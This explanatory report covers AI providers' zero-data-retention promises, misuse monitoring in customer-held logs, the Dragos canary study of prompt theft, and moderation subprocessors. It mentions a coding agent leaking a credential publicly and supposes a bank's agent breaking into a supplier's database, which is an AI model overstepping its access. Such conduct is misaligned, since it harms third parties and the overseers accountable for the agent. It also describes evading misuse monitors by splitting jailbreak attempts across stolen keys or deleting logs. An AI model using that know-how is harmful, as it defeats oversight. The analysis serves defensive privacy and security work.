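| What the alert contains | Full alert for the customer; category and severity for OpenAI | Safety Case without prompts or responses | Safety Case without prompts or responses |
| Who receives it | Customer and OpenAI | Customer; unclear whether Anthropic does | Customer; unclear whether the cloud company does |
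| Who investigates | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Who can suspend access | OpenAI | Presumably Anthropic; EFS procedure not published | The cloud company, under its general abuse rules |

### One alert at a bank

Suppose a thief steals the API key that a bank's coding agent uses. Over three nights, the thief sends 60 requests to prepare an attack on a hospital. They include separate questions about how to list the services on a network, test a password, and copy a large database. Each request passes when checked individually. On the third night, software compares all 60 and raises an alert.

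If the bank uses OpenAI's system, OpenAI might learn that the bank's account has a high-severity problem in the cyberattack category. OpenAI can't read the requests, but their metadata may suggest a stolen key. It could suspend access immediately, which would stop a thief but also the bank's own agent, or it could wait for the bank to investigate.

The bank's security team receives the full alert, opens its log and finds requests that none of its employees sent. It replaces the key and tells OpenAI what happened, but doesn't have to send any of the text.

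With EFS, a Safety Case appears among the bank's other security alerts. EFS looks for stolen credentials, so the case might identify a stolen key as the cause. The bank's analyst finds the requests and replaces the key. But if the alert arrives on a Friday night and nobody opens it until Monday, the thief can keep using the key all weekend, unless Anthropic also receives the signal and acts on it.

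If the bank uses Bedrock, AWS's general rules also let AWS email the address on the bank's account to ask about a suspected violation, and suspend access if the bank doesn't answer. AWS has not said whether a Safety Case would prompt such an email.

In each version, only the bank has the text that names the hospital. The bank would have to warn the hospital itself or give OpenAI or Anthropic the details they need to do so.

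The same alert could also be a false alarm. If the 60 requests came from a security firm the bank had hired to test its defences, the bank could check its schedule and close the case in a minute. OpenAI would see the same category and severity as it would for the thief.

### Is this still zero retention?

If the text is stored in the customer's own account and the provider keeps no copy, the provider has kept its zero data retention (ZDR) promise. OpenAI applies the term ZDR only to the version of Private Safety Processing that works this way. In the version that uses OpenAI's storage, OpenAI would retain the text, though its employees couldn't read it.

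But under the older form of ZDR, a customer could make sure that no copy existed anywhere. The Stack points out that EFS still requires customers to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. Someone who broke into the bank's cloud account could find weeks of prompts there, including any database passwords that the coding agent had read. A law firm that had promised clients not to keep copies of their documents in AI logs would break that promise by turning on EFS. The added risk is smaller for companies that already keep their own transcripts.

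Providers may also need to keep data derived from the text. *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), an article in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, quotes Sanchit Vir Gogia of the analyst firm Greyhound Research, who argues that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. The system could reread the customer's log each time or keep a summary, such as a running risk score for each account. A promise not to keep prompts and responses would not necessarily rule out such a summary.

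The provider would have the most reason to keep derived data if it wanted to compare different customers' logs. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker tries hundreds of variations of one prompt. An attacker with stolen keys from five companies could send a fifth of the variations through each, so each company's log would contain only that fifth. To connect the variations, the software would have to read all five logs together or take derived data out of each, such as fingerprints of similar prompts.

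Neither company has said whether its new system compares different customers' accounts. Without that comparison, the system will miss some attacks that a provider could find in a central log. Customers would want to know what leaves their storage if the system does compare accounts.

### What a customer can verify

The provider's software still reads everything, and a customer can't easily tell what else it does with the text. Gogia thinks the design is feasible and the difficulty is verifying it.

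If the bank holds the encryption key, a cloud key service can record every use of it, so the bank can see when the detection software opened the log. The bank can also withdraw the key if it stops trusting the provider. But the record doesn't show what the software did with the text after decrypting it. Withdrawing the key would also stop the monitoring, and the provider might then refuse to let the bank use the model.

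A technique called confidential computing could give the customer stronger evidence. It processes data inside an enclave, like the one in Xie and colleagues' router, and remote attestation lets someone elsewhere check which program is running there. A provider could combine the two to search a customer's log as follows:

1. The provider loads its detection program into an enclave on its own server or in a cloud.
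2. The chip computes a hash of the program, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
3. The chip signs the hash with a secret key that its manufacturer built in.
4. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version the customer has approved.
5. If they match, the service releases the key to the log in a form that only the enclave can use.
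6. The program decrypts the log inside the enclave, searches it, and sends out only an alert.

If the provider replaced the program with one that also copied prompts to its employees, the hash would change and the customer's service would withhold the key. Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses a similar check. A user's device sends a request to a server only after verifying that the server runs software Apple has published for outside inspection.

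Attestation shows which program is running, but someone still has to examine the program to find out whether it is safe. Providers have a good reason to keep their detectors secret, because an attacker who could study one would learn how to avoid it. A provider could keep its detector secret and still reassure customers by running it inside a small program that they can inspect and that outputs only a category and a severity. With 10 categories and 4 severities, there would be 40 possible alerts, so each would carry just over five bits of information, far too little to contain the text of a contract.

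However, even one alert can reveal confidential information. Suppose an employee of the provider secretly changed the detector to raise an alert whenever a bank's log mentioned a particular merger. The employee would then learn from a single alert that the bank was working on the merger. Under OpenAI's design, the bank would at least have a chance to notice the misuse, because it would receive the full alert and find nothing dangerous in the requests.

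Updates are another difficulty, because a provider will want to change its detector whenever it learns of a new kind of attack, and every change produces a new hash. A customer that examines each version before approving it will sometimes run an outdated detector, while one that approves every update automatically must again trust the provider.

In his conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali presents confidential computing and remote attestation as ways to support strong safeguards without giving people routine access to text. He leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, which builds this kind of infrastructure. He argues that these methods give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems.

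OpenAI may therefore use these techniques in Private Safety Processing, or plan to, but it did not say so when it previewed the system. When Anthropic announced EFS, it promised customers their own keys, access policies and audit logs, but it did not mention attestation either. Going by the two announcements, customers have technical control over storage and keys, but the limits on what the provider's software does with decrypted text depend on the provider's promises and internal controls.

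Large customers have had some say in those limits. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked with Anthropic on who holds the data and keys and what automated review can see. They also discussed when, if ever, a person could look at the data. Anthropic has not published those conditions, so a smaller company can't tell whether they would apply to it.

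### When the customer is the one misusing the model

If the customer is the attacker, it could receive an alert about its own attack and close the case. For example, a criminal group could set up a company, get approval for EFS and tell its security team to ignore every Safety Case.

OpenAI can partly address this because it also receives the category and severity, and can act on them without the customer's agreement. If an account produced a series of high-severity signals and its owner offered no explanation, OpenAI could suspend it without reading any of the logged text. Anthropic could do the same only if it receives the alerts.

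Both providers also limit these arrangements to customers they approve. Anthropic discussed EFS with a quarter of the Fortune 100 and with every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Such companies are unlikely to be fronts for criminals. But neither provider publishes its full approval criteria, so outsiders can't judge how hard it would be for a front company to get approved.

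At an honest company, misuse is more likely to come from dishonest employees or thieves with stolen keys. The company wants to catch both and knows its own staff and systems better than the provider does, so it should be able to investigate these cases well itself.

This arrangement works less well when the truth would embarrass the customer. Suppose a bank's agent breaks into a supplier's database while trying to finish a task, and the bank's security team learns of it from a Safety Case. The bank might fix the agent and not tell the supplier. AI companies have a similar conflict of interest when they investigate their own agents, and OpenAI was slow to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. But if only the bank has the text of the logs, nobody at the provider can contradict the bank's account.

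The customer may also be able to delete evidence of misuse. The Stack reports that customers can store the data under their own retention policies, and the administrator of a storage account can usually delete files from it. A dishonest administrator could remove incriminating requests before the software compared them with later ones.

A provider could make this harder by requiring write-once storage, which blocks changes for a fixed period, or by keeping a hash of each stored record. With the hashes, its software could detect a missing or altered record without the provider keeping the text. Neither company has said whether it does either.

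### Correcting a wrong alert

Anthropic acknowledges that a person adds value by confirming real misuse and clearing false alarms. In both designs, that person works for the customer.

Review by the customer can work better than review by the provider, because the customer may know the context, as the bank knew it had ordered the security test. It also satisfies regulated companies that can't let outsiders see certain documents. But OpenAI decides whether to suspend the account, and it has only a category and a severity. It must either believe the customer or ask for more information.

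Suppose the customer is a law firm defending someone accused of hacking, and its lawyers ask the model to explain malicious code from the case file. OpenAI receives several high-severity signals. The firm could say it is working on a criminal case, but so could a front company. The firm could prove its claim by sharing the prompts, but they may contain privileged material, so it may have to choose between its client's confidentiality and its access to the model.

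The firm could ask for an independent reviewer both sides trust, or share only the requests that caused the alert, with names removed. OpenAI lets customers share "relevant information" and doesn't require the whole log. It has not said how it would decide an appeal from a customer that shares nothing.

The detector's errors may also last longer. A provider that reads flagged text can see that its detector keeps mistaking legal work for hacking, and correct it. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not use the text in EFS to train models or classifiers. Anthropic could still learn about such errors from customers' complaints, but not from customers who dismiss false alarms without reporting them.

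### Who pays for storage and review

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS or change its API prices or usage limits for customers who adopt it. The customer's cloud company bills the customer for storing the text, reading and writing it, and moving it out of the cloud.

Storing the logs should be cheap for most companies. If a bank sends 10 million requests a month and each produces 100 kilobytes of text, the total is 1,000 gigabytes. At 2 cents a gigabyte, a month's storage would cost $20.

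Reading the log repeatedly could cost much more. If moving data out of the cloud costs 9 cents a gigabyte, the provider's software would add $90 to the bill each time it read the whole month's log from outside, or $2,700 if it did so every day for 30 days. The software could instead read each request once and keep a summary, which would cut the cost to $90 a month but create another stored record of the bank's activity. If Amazon or Google runs the software in the same region as the log, the bank might avoid most of the transfer charge.

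The bank's largest expense would probably be staff. Help Net Security points out that a regulated company using EFS has to staff the alert queue itself. If the software raised 20 alerts a day and each took half an hour to check, reviewers would have ten hours of work a day, including weekends. They would also need permission to read colleagues' prompts, some of which might concern legal or personnel matters.

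Large banks already employ people to watch for misconduct by their own staff, and told Anthropic that they wanted help extending this monitoring to agents. A hospital with two security employees would find this monitoring harder, and might prefer to let Anthropic store its text for 30 days and review the alerts, if the hospital's duties to patients allow this.

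## Routers and resellers: the Dragos test with two million planted secrets

Customers can decide who stores their logs only if they know which companies receive their prompts, and a company that buys through a router often doesn't know. In 2026, the industrial security company Dragos planted secrets in nearly two million prompts, sent the prompts to widely used AI services, and waited to see who used the secrets. HD Moore, Dragos's chief research officer, published the results on November 19. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports break-ins at three providers, theft of prompts, and providers that had ignored zero data retention (ZDR) settings.

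### How a planted secret works

A canary token is a secret with no legitimate use, so anyone who uses it must have read the place where its owner planted it. Dragos used web links, hostnames, passwords and keys to AWS accounts. The keys were real but opened empty accounts that recorded every action, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* (2026).

The team sent its prompts between July and November and put each secret in exactly one request. If someone used a key in October, Dragos could look up the request that had carried it, along with the model, the router and the privacy setting.

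This identifies the request, but not which company along the way leaked it. A tester can narrow that down by comparing routes. For example, the tester could send one group of keys through router A to host P, a second through router A to host Q, and a third through router B to host P. If strangers use keys from both groups sent to host P but none from the group sent to host Q, the leak is probably at host P.

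Dragos also needed to know which companies were on each route, so it built what Moore calls "something like traceroute for AI inference". Traceroute is a standard program that lists the machines between two computers on the internet. Each request included the address of an image on Dragos's server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its network address and the time of the fetch. Dragos also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router included the next company's error message in its own, so the reply showed the chain of companies.

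The team traced about 2,000 routes this way. Several hundred of them included a system that it could not identify.

### Intruders at the provider

Dragos found attackers stealing data from at least three companies that host models, none of which knew until Dragos told them. The earliest break-in happened in mid-July.

In the largest theft, attackers took every request that Dragos sent to one provider during a few short windows in late October. The requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, and the attackers tested some of them within hours. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that the attackers listed the accounts' storage, searched for more passwords, and tried to add their own users so they could return. Altogether, the stolen keys led to tens of thousands of calls to AWS.

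Some of the keys came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. Dragos infers that the attackers copied requests as they arrived. KBY Technologies points out that this explanation is unconfirmed. If it is correct, the attackers had the text before the provider could apply any retention setting.

In the other two break-ins, some of the stolen requests were marked ZDR. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. That is true for requests that arrive while the attacker is watching, but retention still affects how many earlier requests the attacker can take. An intruder who spends one day inside a provider could get one day of prompts from a customer with ZDR, and 31 days from a customer whose prompts are kept for 30 days.

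Dragos says the attackers almost certainly copied real customers' requests too, because the providers handled them alongside the bait.

Dragos did not name the three companies, but two providers have published accounts of thefts. Together AI's *Security event* (2026) tells customers that some prompts they sent in June and July were leaked. Faisal (2026) explains in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that Together had stored samples of prompts for software testing in a private online repository. One of its AI coding agents then put a credential for that repository into the company's public code. An outsider used the credential to download the samples, which included five decoy credentials planted by security researchers.

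Together's engineers had kept the samples to test software, so a customer who asked only about abuse monitoring logs and application state would not have learned that the samples existed. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Dragos* that Together has since made ZDR the default for new accounts. That will prevent a repeat only if the engineers also leave ZDR requests out of their samples.

Cornelißen reports that the attacker took over a server at Phala, another provider, which had put the server into service without its full protections. The attacker could read requests while the server processed them, and so did not need a stored copy. The theft affected requests for one DeepSeek model that customers sent through OpenRouter over 18 days, from October 21 to November 8.

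### Sellers who read what they resell

On some marketplaces for AI models, each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Dragos found that sellers on one such marketplace offered models cheaply, turned on request logging and collected the prompts customers sent them, without having to break into anything.

The sellers that Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, tried to log in to Dragos's test servers by typing in passwords by hand from two prompts. The same machine tested several of the planted AWS keys.

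One of those keys had gone through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. A customer could have read the router's terms carefully and still not known that a stranger in France might receive their prompts. The router's operator has told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped.

A seller can also change a prompt before passing it on. One seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) to every prompt. Additions like this could affect the model's answers, and customers who pay by the token might be charged for them.

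According to Cornelißen, Dragos says that some of the cheap capacity on these marketplaces comes from stolen keys. If a seller used a bank's stolen key to answer other people's requests, and the bank used Anthropic's new safeguards, those people's prompts would be saved in the bank's own cloud storage. A misuse alert would go to the bank, which would have no record of who had written the prompt.

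Hosts can also forward requests by mistake. Novita, which hosts MiniMax's models, says a routing error sent some customers' requests to MiniMax's own API. According to Cornelißen, Novita has warned that third parties may have read or stored the contents, but has not given dates.

### MiniMax's security monitoring

Between July and October, a Chinese AI lab's systems opened the planted links in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to the lab's models. They opened links in about two-thirds of the requests marked "no data collection" or zero data retention (ZDR), so these settings seem to have given customers no protection. The lab's systems also opened links in prompts that Dragos sent to US companies reselling the lab's models.

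Dragos did not name the lab in its study, but The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) relays a Reuters report in which Dragos identified MiniMax as the company that exposed data from users who had opted out of storage.

According to 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, OpenRouter had already emailed its users to warn that third parties might have read the prompts they sent to MiniMax's models and the outputs they received. Visits to the test links had come 40 to 130 hours after the requests. OpenRouter withdrew MiniMax's zero data retention (ZDR) label and advised users to replace their keys.

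MiniMax gave its explanation on November 24. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), an article by the anoni.net community, summarises the company's notice. MiniMax's security monitoring system had:

1. extracted web addresses from some of the requests that other companies forwarded to it;
2. stored the addresses in security logs;
3. automatically visited some of them.

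Some of these requests were marked ZDR. MiniMax says it recorded only web addresses and IP addresses, and has deleted the web addresses. It has also turned off the mechanism on the forwarding routes it has confirmed. Apart from the visits to the links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that anyone had disclosed prompts or responses to third parties.

MiniMax's security monitoring may have had a reasonable purpose. Email services, for example, open links in messages to look for malware. But a web address in a prompt is part of the prompt, so MiniMax's system copied some of the customer's text, unlike the classifier results Anthropic keeps for ZDR customers, which record a judgment about the text. OpenRouter defines ZDR as no storage for any period, so MiniMax's system broke that promise whenever it saved a link from a ZDR request.

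A saved link can also expose data that was not in the prompt. Suppose a bank's coding agent sends a request containing a temporary download link for a customer file. Anyone with the link can open the file without a password, so a monitoring system that visits the link receives the file.

MiniMax's explanation fits the delayed visits to the links, and it could also explain how one link ended up in a workplace chat. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent one prompt, someone posted its secret link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app. Within two minutes, people had opened it on three desktops and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, so someone had kept the full link for more than three weeks. The Hacker News concludes that whoever posted the link was reading a stored copy of the full prompt, but a log of web addresses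 would have been enough. An employee looking into Dragos's complaint could have searched the log for those eight characters and sent the result to colleagues.

A program on a different company's cloud also tried to copy private code repositories mentioned in the prompts, but only when the prompts went to MiniMax's models. Software that checks web pages would not normally do that. MiniMax may have had a separate tool for code, or someone else may have had access to the prompts or the log.

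Outsiders may now struggle to settle this. Deleting the web addresses protects MiniMax's users, but unless the company kept a copy, nobody can use the log to count the people affected. As a precaution, Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, advises anyone who used any of three MiniMax models on its platform to treat every secret they sent as exposed.

### OpenRouter's response

On November 22, OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew ZDR eligibility from 125 endpoints, each of which is one provider's version of one model. According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), researchers had flagged some of the providers behind these endpoints, and OpenRouter removed other endpoints as a precaution, so the 125 may include endpoints that did not leak data. OpenRouter notified all customers who might have been affected and says the findings showed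 no breach of its own systems.

The three providers that OpenRouter removed may not be the three that attackers broke into. As of December 1, OpenRouter had not named the providers it removed, and neither company has said whether the two groups are the same.

The 125 withdrawals show that a ZDR setting can do little by itself. When a customer turns on the setting in OpenRouter's API, OpenRouter sends the request only to endpoints on its ZDR list, but the setting can't control what those providers do with the text. Customers who relied on it before November 22 may have sent sensitive prompts to endpoints that OpenRouter no longer considers eligible.

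Customers can also confuse ZDR with two other OpenRouter settings. The data collection setting allows providers that may store prompts unless the customer changes it to "deny". The training setting excludes providers that train on customers' data but not those that only store it.

OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to test providers continuously and is checking network routes for undisclosed forwarding. It requires "appropriate assurances and validation" before restoring an endpoint's eligibility.

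### What canary tests can prove

Someone who uses a planted key must have obtained it, because nobody could guess it. But different kinds of use prove different things.

Visits to links are weaker evidence than attempts to use keys, because some AI services open links to answer a question. A visit one second after the request may be part of the service, but timing can rule this out. One large US provider was still visiting a link more than two months after Dragos had sent a single request to its search service. The provider had evidently kept the link, but perhaps in a search index without the rest of the prompt.

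Even an attempt to use a key is not always theft, because some security tools test whether the keys they find still work. But these tools don't normally try to create new users in the account, which the attackers in October tried to do.

| Failure | What a canary test can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder at the provider | Someone took the secret, and probably which provider lost it and roughly when | How the intruder got in, and whether the stolen text was live or stored |
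| A seller that logs requests | The seller, or someone with access to its log, read the prompt | Which other sellers keep logs but never try the secrets |
| A provider that ignores ZDR | If the use comes long after the request, someone kept at least the secret | Whether the provider kept the rest of the prompt, and whether it ever received the ZDR setting |

The test's main weakness is that it detects only people and systems that use what they read. Suppose Dragos had spread its two million prompts evenly over 2,000 routes, so that each route carried 1,000 prompts, with one secret in each. If a thief on one route tried each secret with a probability of 1 in 100, Dragos would almost certainly catch them. At 1 in 1,000, it would miss them about 37% of the time. It would never detect a company that stored all 1,000 prompts but didn't use the secrets.

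OpenRouter's future checks will have the same limit. A provider that knew about them could stop its systems from opening links and still store prompts. If a provider fails the test, OpenRouter has good grounds to withdraw the provider's ZDR label, but a provider that passes may still be keeping everything. Ruling that out would require inspecting its systems or using a technical check such as remote attestation.

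Dragos recommends that developers run a small version of the test themselves. A bank could put a fake AWS key in a configuration file that its coding agent reads, using a different key for each router or host. If anyone tried a key, the bank would know which route to stop using and which real passwords to replace.

### Why a ZDR promise may not reach every company

A contract normally binds only the companies that sign it. Suppose a router signs a contract promising a bank zero data retention (ZDR), and a host signs one making the same promise to the router. When the host is busy, it sends some of the bank's requests to a marketplace seller that has made no such promise. The seller can keep the bank's prompts without breaking any contract.

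The ZDR setting doesn't solve this, because it is an instruction in a request and the host may not pass it on. Even if the host does, the seller's software may not recognise the instruction, and the seller has not agreed to follow it. The bank could hold the router responsible for what the host did, and privacy law may give the seller duties of its own. But the bank is unlikely to pursue either if it doesn't know the seller exists.

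In *Dragos Canary Study*, McDaniel (2026) therefore advises companies to keep secrets out of prompts. He works for GitGuardian, which sells software for this, but the advice holds for every kind of failure Dragos found. Removing passwords and keys would not protect the rest of a prompt, such as a client's contract.

### Direct contracts with large developers

According to the anoni.net article, Dragos considers a direct contract with a major provider the option with the least exposure for customers who don't run their own models. Their text then doesn't pass through a router or marketplace sellers. They can also negotiate with the company that will process it, although that company may use subcontractors.

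An intruder could still break into the provider, and the provider's systems could keep text it had promised not to store. Dragos saw large US providers revisit links after a request, so this behaviour isn't limited to small hosts or Chinese labs.

Dragos's study names no providers, so readers can't use it to work out how often prompts leaked from any particular developer or whether OpenAI or Anthropic broke a ZDR promise. Even if a planted secret came back from a ZDR request to one of these two companies, the company might not have broken its contract, since both list exceptions under which they may keep some content.

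The MiniMax case is probably the most relevant part of the study for customers of large developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic also screen ZDR requests for misuse. A bank negotiating a direct contract could ask whether the developer keeps any screening results that include words, names or links copied from the bank's prompts.

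## Moderation vendors, contractors and other outside staff

Customers who contract directly with a developer keep their prompts away from routers and marketplace sellers, but the developer also hires other companies. OpenAI uses two outside firms to help review prompts that its software has flagged. One of them, TaskUs, works on OpenAI's data in the Philippines.

Developers name such companies in published lists of subprocessors. OpenAI last updated its list on July 9, 2026. ConductAtlas saved a copy of Anthropic's list on July 21, and Google last changed its Google Cloud list on November 10, 2025.

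### Which companies the developers use

The lists describe each company's job but rarely specify whether it receives prompts or only metadata. Much of the last column below is therefore inferred from the job. The table leaves out a few companies with narrow roles, such as the one that turns Claude's text into speech.

| Work | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud | What the companies probably receive |
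|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting and network traffic | Microsoft, CoreWeave, Oracle, Google, AWS, Cerebras, Cloudflare | Google, AWS, Microsoft, Cloudflare | Mostly Google's own affiliates | Content |
| Human review of flagged content | TaskUs and Accenture, with software from Cinder | None | None | Content |
| Automated fraud and abuse detection | None | Sift, Arkose Labs; Persona and Yoti for consumers | None | Account and device details; proof of identity for Persona and Yoti |
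| Customer support | TaskUs, Accenture, Intercom, Salesforce, Pylon | Intercom, Nutun, Boldr, Sentry | Accenture, Cognizant, Deloitte and others | Content, if the customer puts it in a ticket |
| Data warehousing and transfer | Snowflake, Confluent, Fivetran | None | None | Some content |
| Analytics and messages to users | None | Twilio, Iterable | None | Contact details and other metadata |
| Web search | None | Brave, TurboPuffer | None | Search queries, which can repeat parts of a prompt |
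| Data labelling | None | None | Cognizant, GlobalLogic, Innodata, Tata, Teleperformance, Uber | Datasets that customers submit for labelling |
| Login and billing | Okta, WorkOS | WorkOS, Stripe | None | Account details |

OpenAI does not use Snowflake, Confluent or Cinder for API customers with zero data retention (ZDR). This suggests that all three handle stored content for other customers, since OpenAI would have little reason to exclude them under ZDR if they received only metadata.

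Outside moderators' access also depends on the product. TaskUs and Accenture help moderate content from the API and from ChatGPT Business, the plan for smaller companies. For ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, OpenAI lists only TaskUs as a moderator, and only of GPTs, which are customised versions of ChatGPT. If a company keeps a GPT private, moderation starts only when the company asks for it, for example after an employee reports the GPT. An outside moderator therefore seems less likely to read a contract pasted into ChatGPT Enterprise than one sent through the API.

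Anthropic's list includes no company that reviews content. This fits Anthropic's promise in June that only its own approved reviewers would open stored conversations. But a list of companies might not include individual contractors who work under Anthropic's direct supervision. Anthropic stores data in the United States, but it may carry out safety reviews in any country where it or its affiliates operate.

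### How a flagged prompt reaches an outside reviewer

Suppose the bank's coding agent uses OpenAI's API without ZDR. A developer asks it to check whether some old passwords still work on the payments server, and OpenAI's software flags the request as a possible attack.

OpenAI may copy a sample of flagged content to Cinder's platform, where a reviewer from TaskUs or Accenture can read it. OpenAI says it shares content with the platform only after a flag, and that its subprocessors may use the content only to help with its review. OpenAI presumably makes the final decision about the account, but it does not publish rules for when a reviewer must pass a case to a more senior employee.

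Cinder may keep the sample for "the period of review", for which OpenAI gives no maximum length. Deleting the sample from Cinder would not delete the original, which can stay in OpenAI's abuse monitoring log for up to 30 days, or longer in some cases.

Sharing only a sample limits how much the reviewer learns about the bank, but it can also make a mistake more likely. An earlier request that OpenAI did not share may contain the sentence that would clear the developer, such as an instruction from the bank's security chief to test the passwords. OpenAI also does not promise to remove names or passwords from a sample, so the reviewer might see the bank's old passwords if the flagged request contained them.

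OpenAI's security rules require suppliers to approve each request for access to systems that hold OpenAI's data, and to check at least once a quarter that everyone with access still needs it. If a supplier forgot to remove the access of a reviewer who had changed jobs, it might not catch the mistake until the next quarterly check, up to three months later.

### Review, labelling and support are different jobs

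Reviewers check flagged text to see whether someone has broken the rules. Labellers mark or rate examples, often so that a developer can train a model on them. Support staff answer customers' questions. A customer who refuses one kind of access can still be subject to another.

OpenAI does not train on API data by default, so its labellers should have no reason to read the bank's prompts. Consumers have less protection. OpenAI, in its guidance for ChatGPT and its other consumer services, allows authorised employees and service providers to open content for four purposes:

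- to investigate abuse or a security incident;
- to help a user who has asked for support, or to fix a fault in the product;
- to handle legal matters;
- to improve its models, unless the user has opted out.

Opting out of training therefore rules out only the last of these. OpenAI promises consumers that it logs all access to their content and limits that access to people who need it for their work. It also tells them not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review.

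Google says its Cloud labellers label datasets that customers submit, following the customers' instructions. Uber employs labellers for Google in four countries. The labellers' presence on the list doesn't mean that they read ordinary prompts to Gemini. Google also uses outside transcribers for its speech recognition service, but only for customers who choose to let it log their audio.

OpenAI and Google both say that outside support staff see customer data only if the customer shares it in a support case. Google makes an exception for one product, Apigee, where an administrator can turn on access. A customer can easily share too much. If the bank's coding agent crashes and a developer attaches the whole transcript to a ticket, the support company receives every file and password in it. ZDR does not prevent this, because the developer has sent a new copy.

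TaskUs and Accenture each do support and moderation for OpenAI. The two jobs have different rules about when staff may see content, but the list doesn't show whether the same people do both.

### The Mixpanel breach

In November 2025, an attacker stole data about OpenAI's customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company. OpenAI had been using Mixpanel to study how people used the website where developers manage their API accounts. The attacker got in after sending a deceptive text message, according to SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users' account data* (2025).

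The stolen data were metadata. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers, and states that the attacker took no prompts, responses, passwords or API keys. Most of the people affected were API users. In December, OpenAI added that the breach also affected some ChatGPT users who had submitted help tickets or logged in to the developer website.

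ZDR would not have protected these customers, because it does not cover account data. Metadata can also help an attacker get at content later. Someone who knows a developer's name, employer and email address can pose as OpenAI and write a convincing message asking for an API key. OpenAI warned its users about such messages.

The breach also shows that a developer may depend on its vendor to find out who is affected. Mixpanel learned of the attack around November 9 and told OpenAI it was investigating, but did not give OpenAI the affected data until November 25. OpenAI announced the breach the next day. It stopped using Mixpanel and began further security reviews of its other vendors.

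A similar theft from a moderation vendor would be worse for each customer whose data was taken, because the vendor holds text. It might affect fewer customers, since Cinder is supposed to receive only flagged samples and keep them only during a review. Together AI's 2026 leak exposed prompts, but Together had stored those samples itself, so the leak is better evidence about a provider's own engineers than about its vendors.

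### Does "no third party sees your data" hold up?

Some companies that OpenAI hires see some of the data that customers send to its API. If "third party" includes these companies, a salesperson or a customer's privacy notice would be wrong to say that no third party sees this data.

OpenAI lists 19 outside subprocessors, 17 of them for the API. With zero data retention (ZDR), the number falls to 14. Seven of those 14 provide cloud infrastructure or carry network traffic. Five do customer support, and two of those five also moderate content. The other two handle logins and data transfer for one older product.

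The claim is more accurate if "sees" means that a person reads the text, because cloud companies' machines can run a model without any employee looking at the prompts. Outside moderators are the clearest exception. OpenAI's wording on stored API data, which ConductAtlas quotes, allows access by "specialized third-party contractors" as well as employees.

For most ZDR customers, OpenAI stores no text for a contractor to read later. It does keep images that may be child sexual abuse material, but does not say whether employees or contractors review them. OpenAI does not use Cinder's platform for ZDR customers, so it presumably sends these images to reviewers another way.

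OpenAI does not make the broad claim on its main business privacy page. It promises there to keep customers' data confidential and to encrypt data passing between itself and its service providers, but that encryption doesn't stop the providers from reading the data.

A company could truthfully make a narrower promise. With ZDR, for example, it might tell clients that outside companies process their documents to produce an answer, but that no outside moderator reads the text in normal use. The promise would have to exclude support tickets and flagged images.

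### How customers learn about a new company

Under OpenAI's data processing addendum, customers give OpenAI general permission to hire subprocessors. OpenAI may announce a change in a blog post, inside its service or by other reasonable means, and it emails customers who have subscribed to updates. A customer then has 30 days to object.

Anthropic promises reasonable notice before a new subprocessor gets access to personal data. The customer has 15 days to object, based on a reasonable concern about privacy or security, and Anthropic treats silence as consent. A bank whose supplier committee meets once a month could easily miss this deadline.

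These lists change. StackPosture's *Anthropic subprocessors* (2026) recorded 18 companies on June 10. By July 21, Anthropic had added Persona and Yoti, which check consumers' identities, bringing the total to 20. The change did not affect business customers. StackPosture points out that companies typically overwrite their old lists, so a customer who may later want to know who could read its prompts should save dated copies.

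A vendor can change who handles customer text by adding a subprocessor. Berry (2026), in *OpenAI Subprocessor Role Changes Copilot’s Risk Profile*, reports that Microsoft added OpenAI as a subprocessor for parts of Microsoft 365 Copilot in June 2026. OpenAI's own systems can now handle some Copilot requests, though by default these run on systems that Microsoft operates. A company that chose Copilot to keep its documents away from OpenAI would need to notice the change and check whether it affects the features it uses.

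### What the lists leave out

OpenAI's list doesn't show how many people at TaskUs and Accenture review content, how many prompts they read, or what share of flagged content OpenAI sends them. Customers therefore can't estimate the chance that an outsider will read one of their prompts. If OpenAI published how many samples it shared each month, customers could compare that number with the total number of requests without learning anything about other customers.

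The lists give countries, but not always for each job. OpenAI lists the United States, Canada and the Philippines for Accenture, which does both support and moderation, so Accenture might review flagged prompts in all three countries or only one. The lists also don't describe the reviewers' training or the languages they read.

The lists also omit the companies that a subprocessor hires. Arkose Labs, which detects fraud for Anthropic, has its own list of subprocessors, and that list includes Anthropic, which it uses for analytics. Data about Anthropic's users could therefore pass from Anthropic to Arkose Labs and back, although Arkose Labs might not use Anthropic's service for that data.

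A developer's list may omit some vendors because of how the developer defines it. OpenAI's list covers companies that process "Customer Data" as its contract defines the term, so a vendor that handles only other records, such as website visits, might not appear. The July 2026 list has no web analytics company, but OpenAI may still use them.

### Why a developer might use outside reviewers

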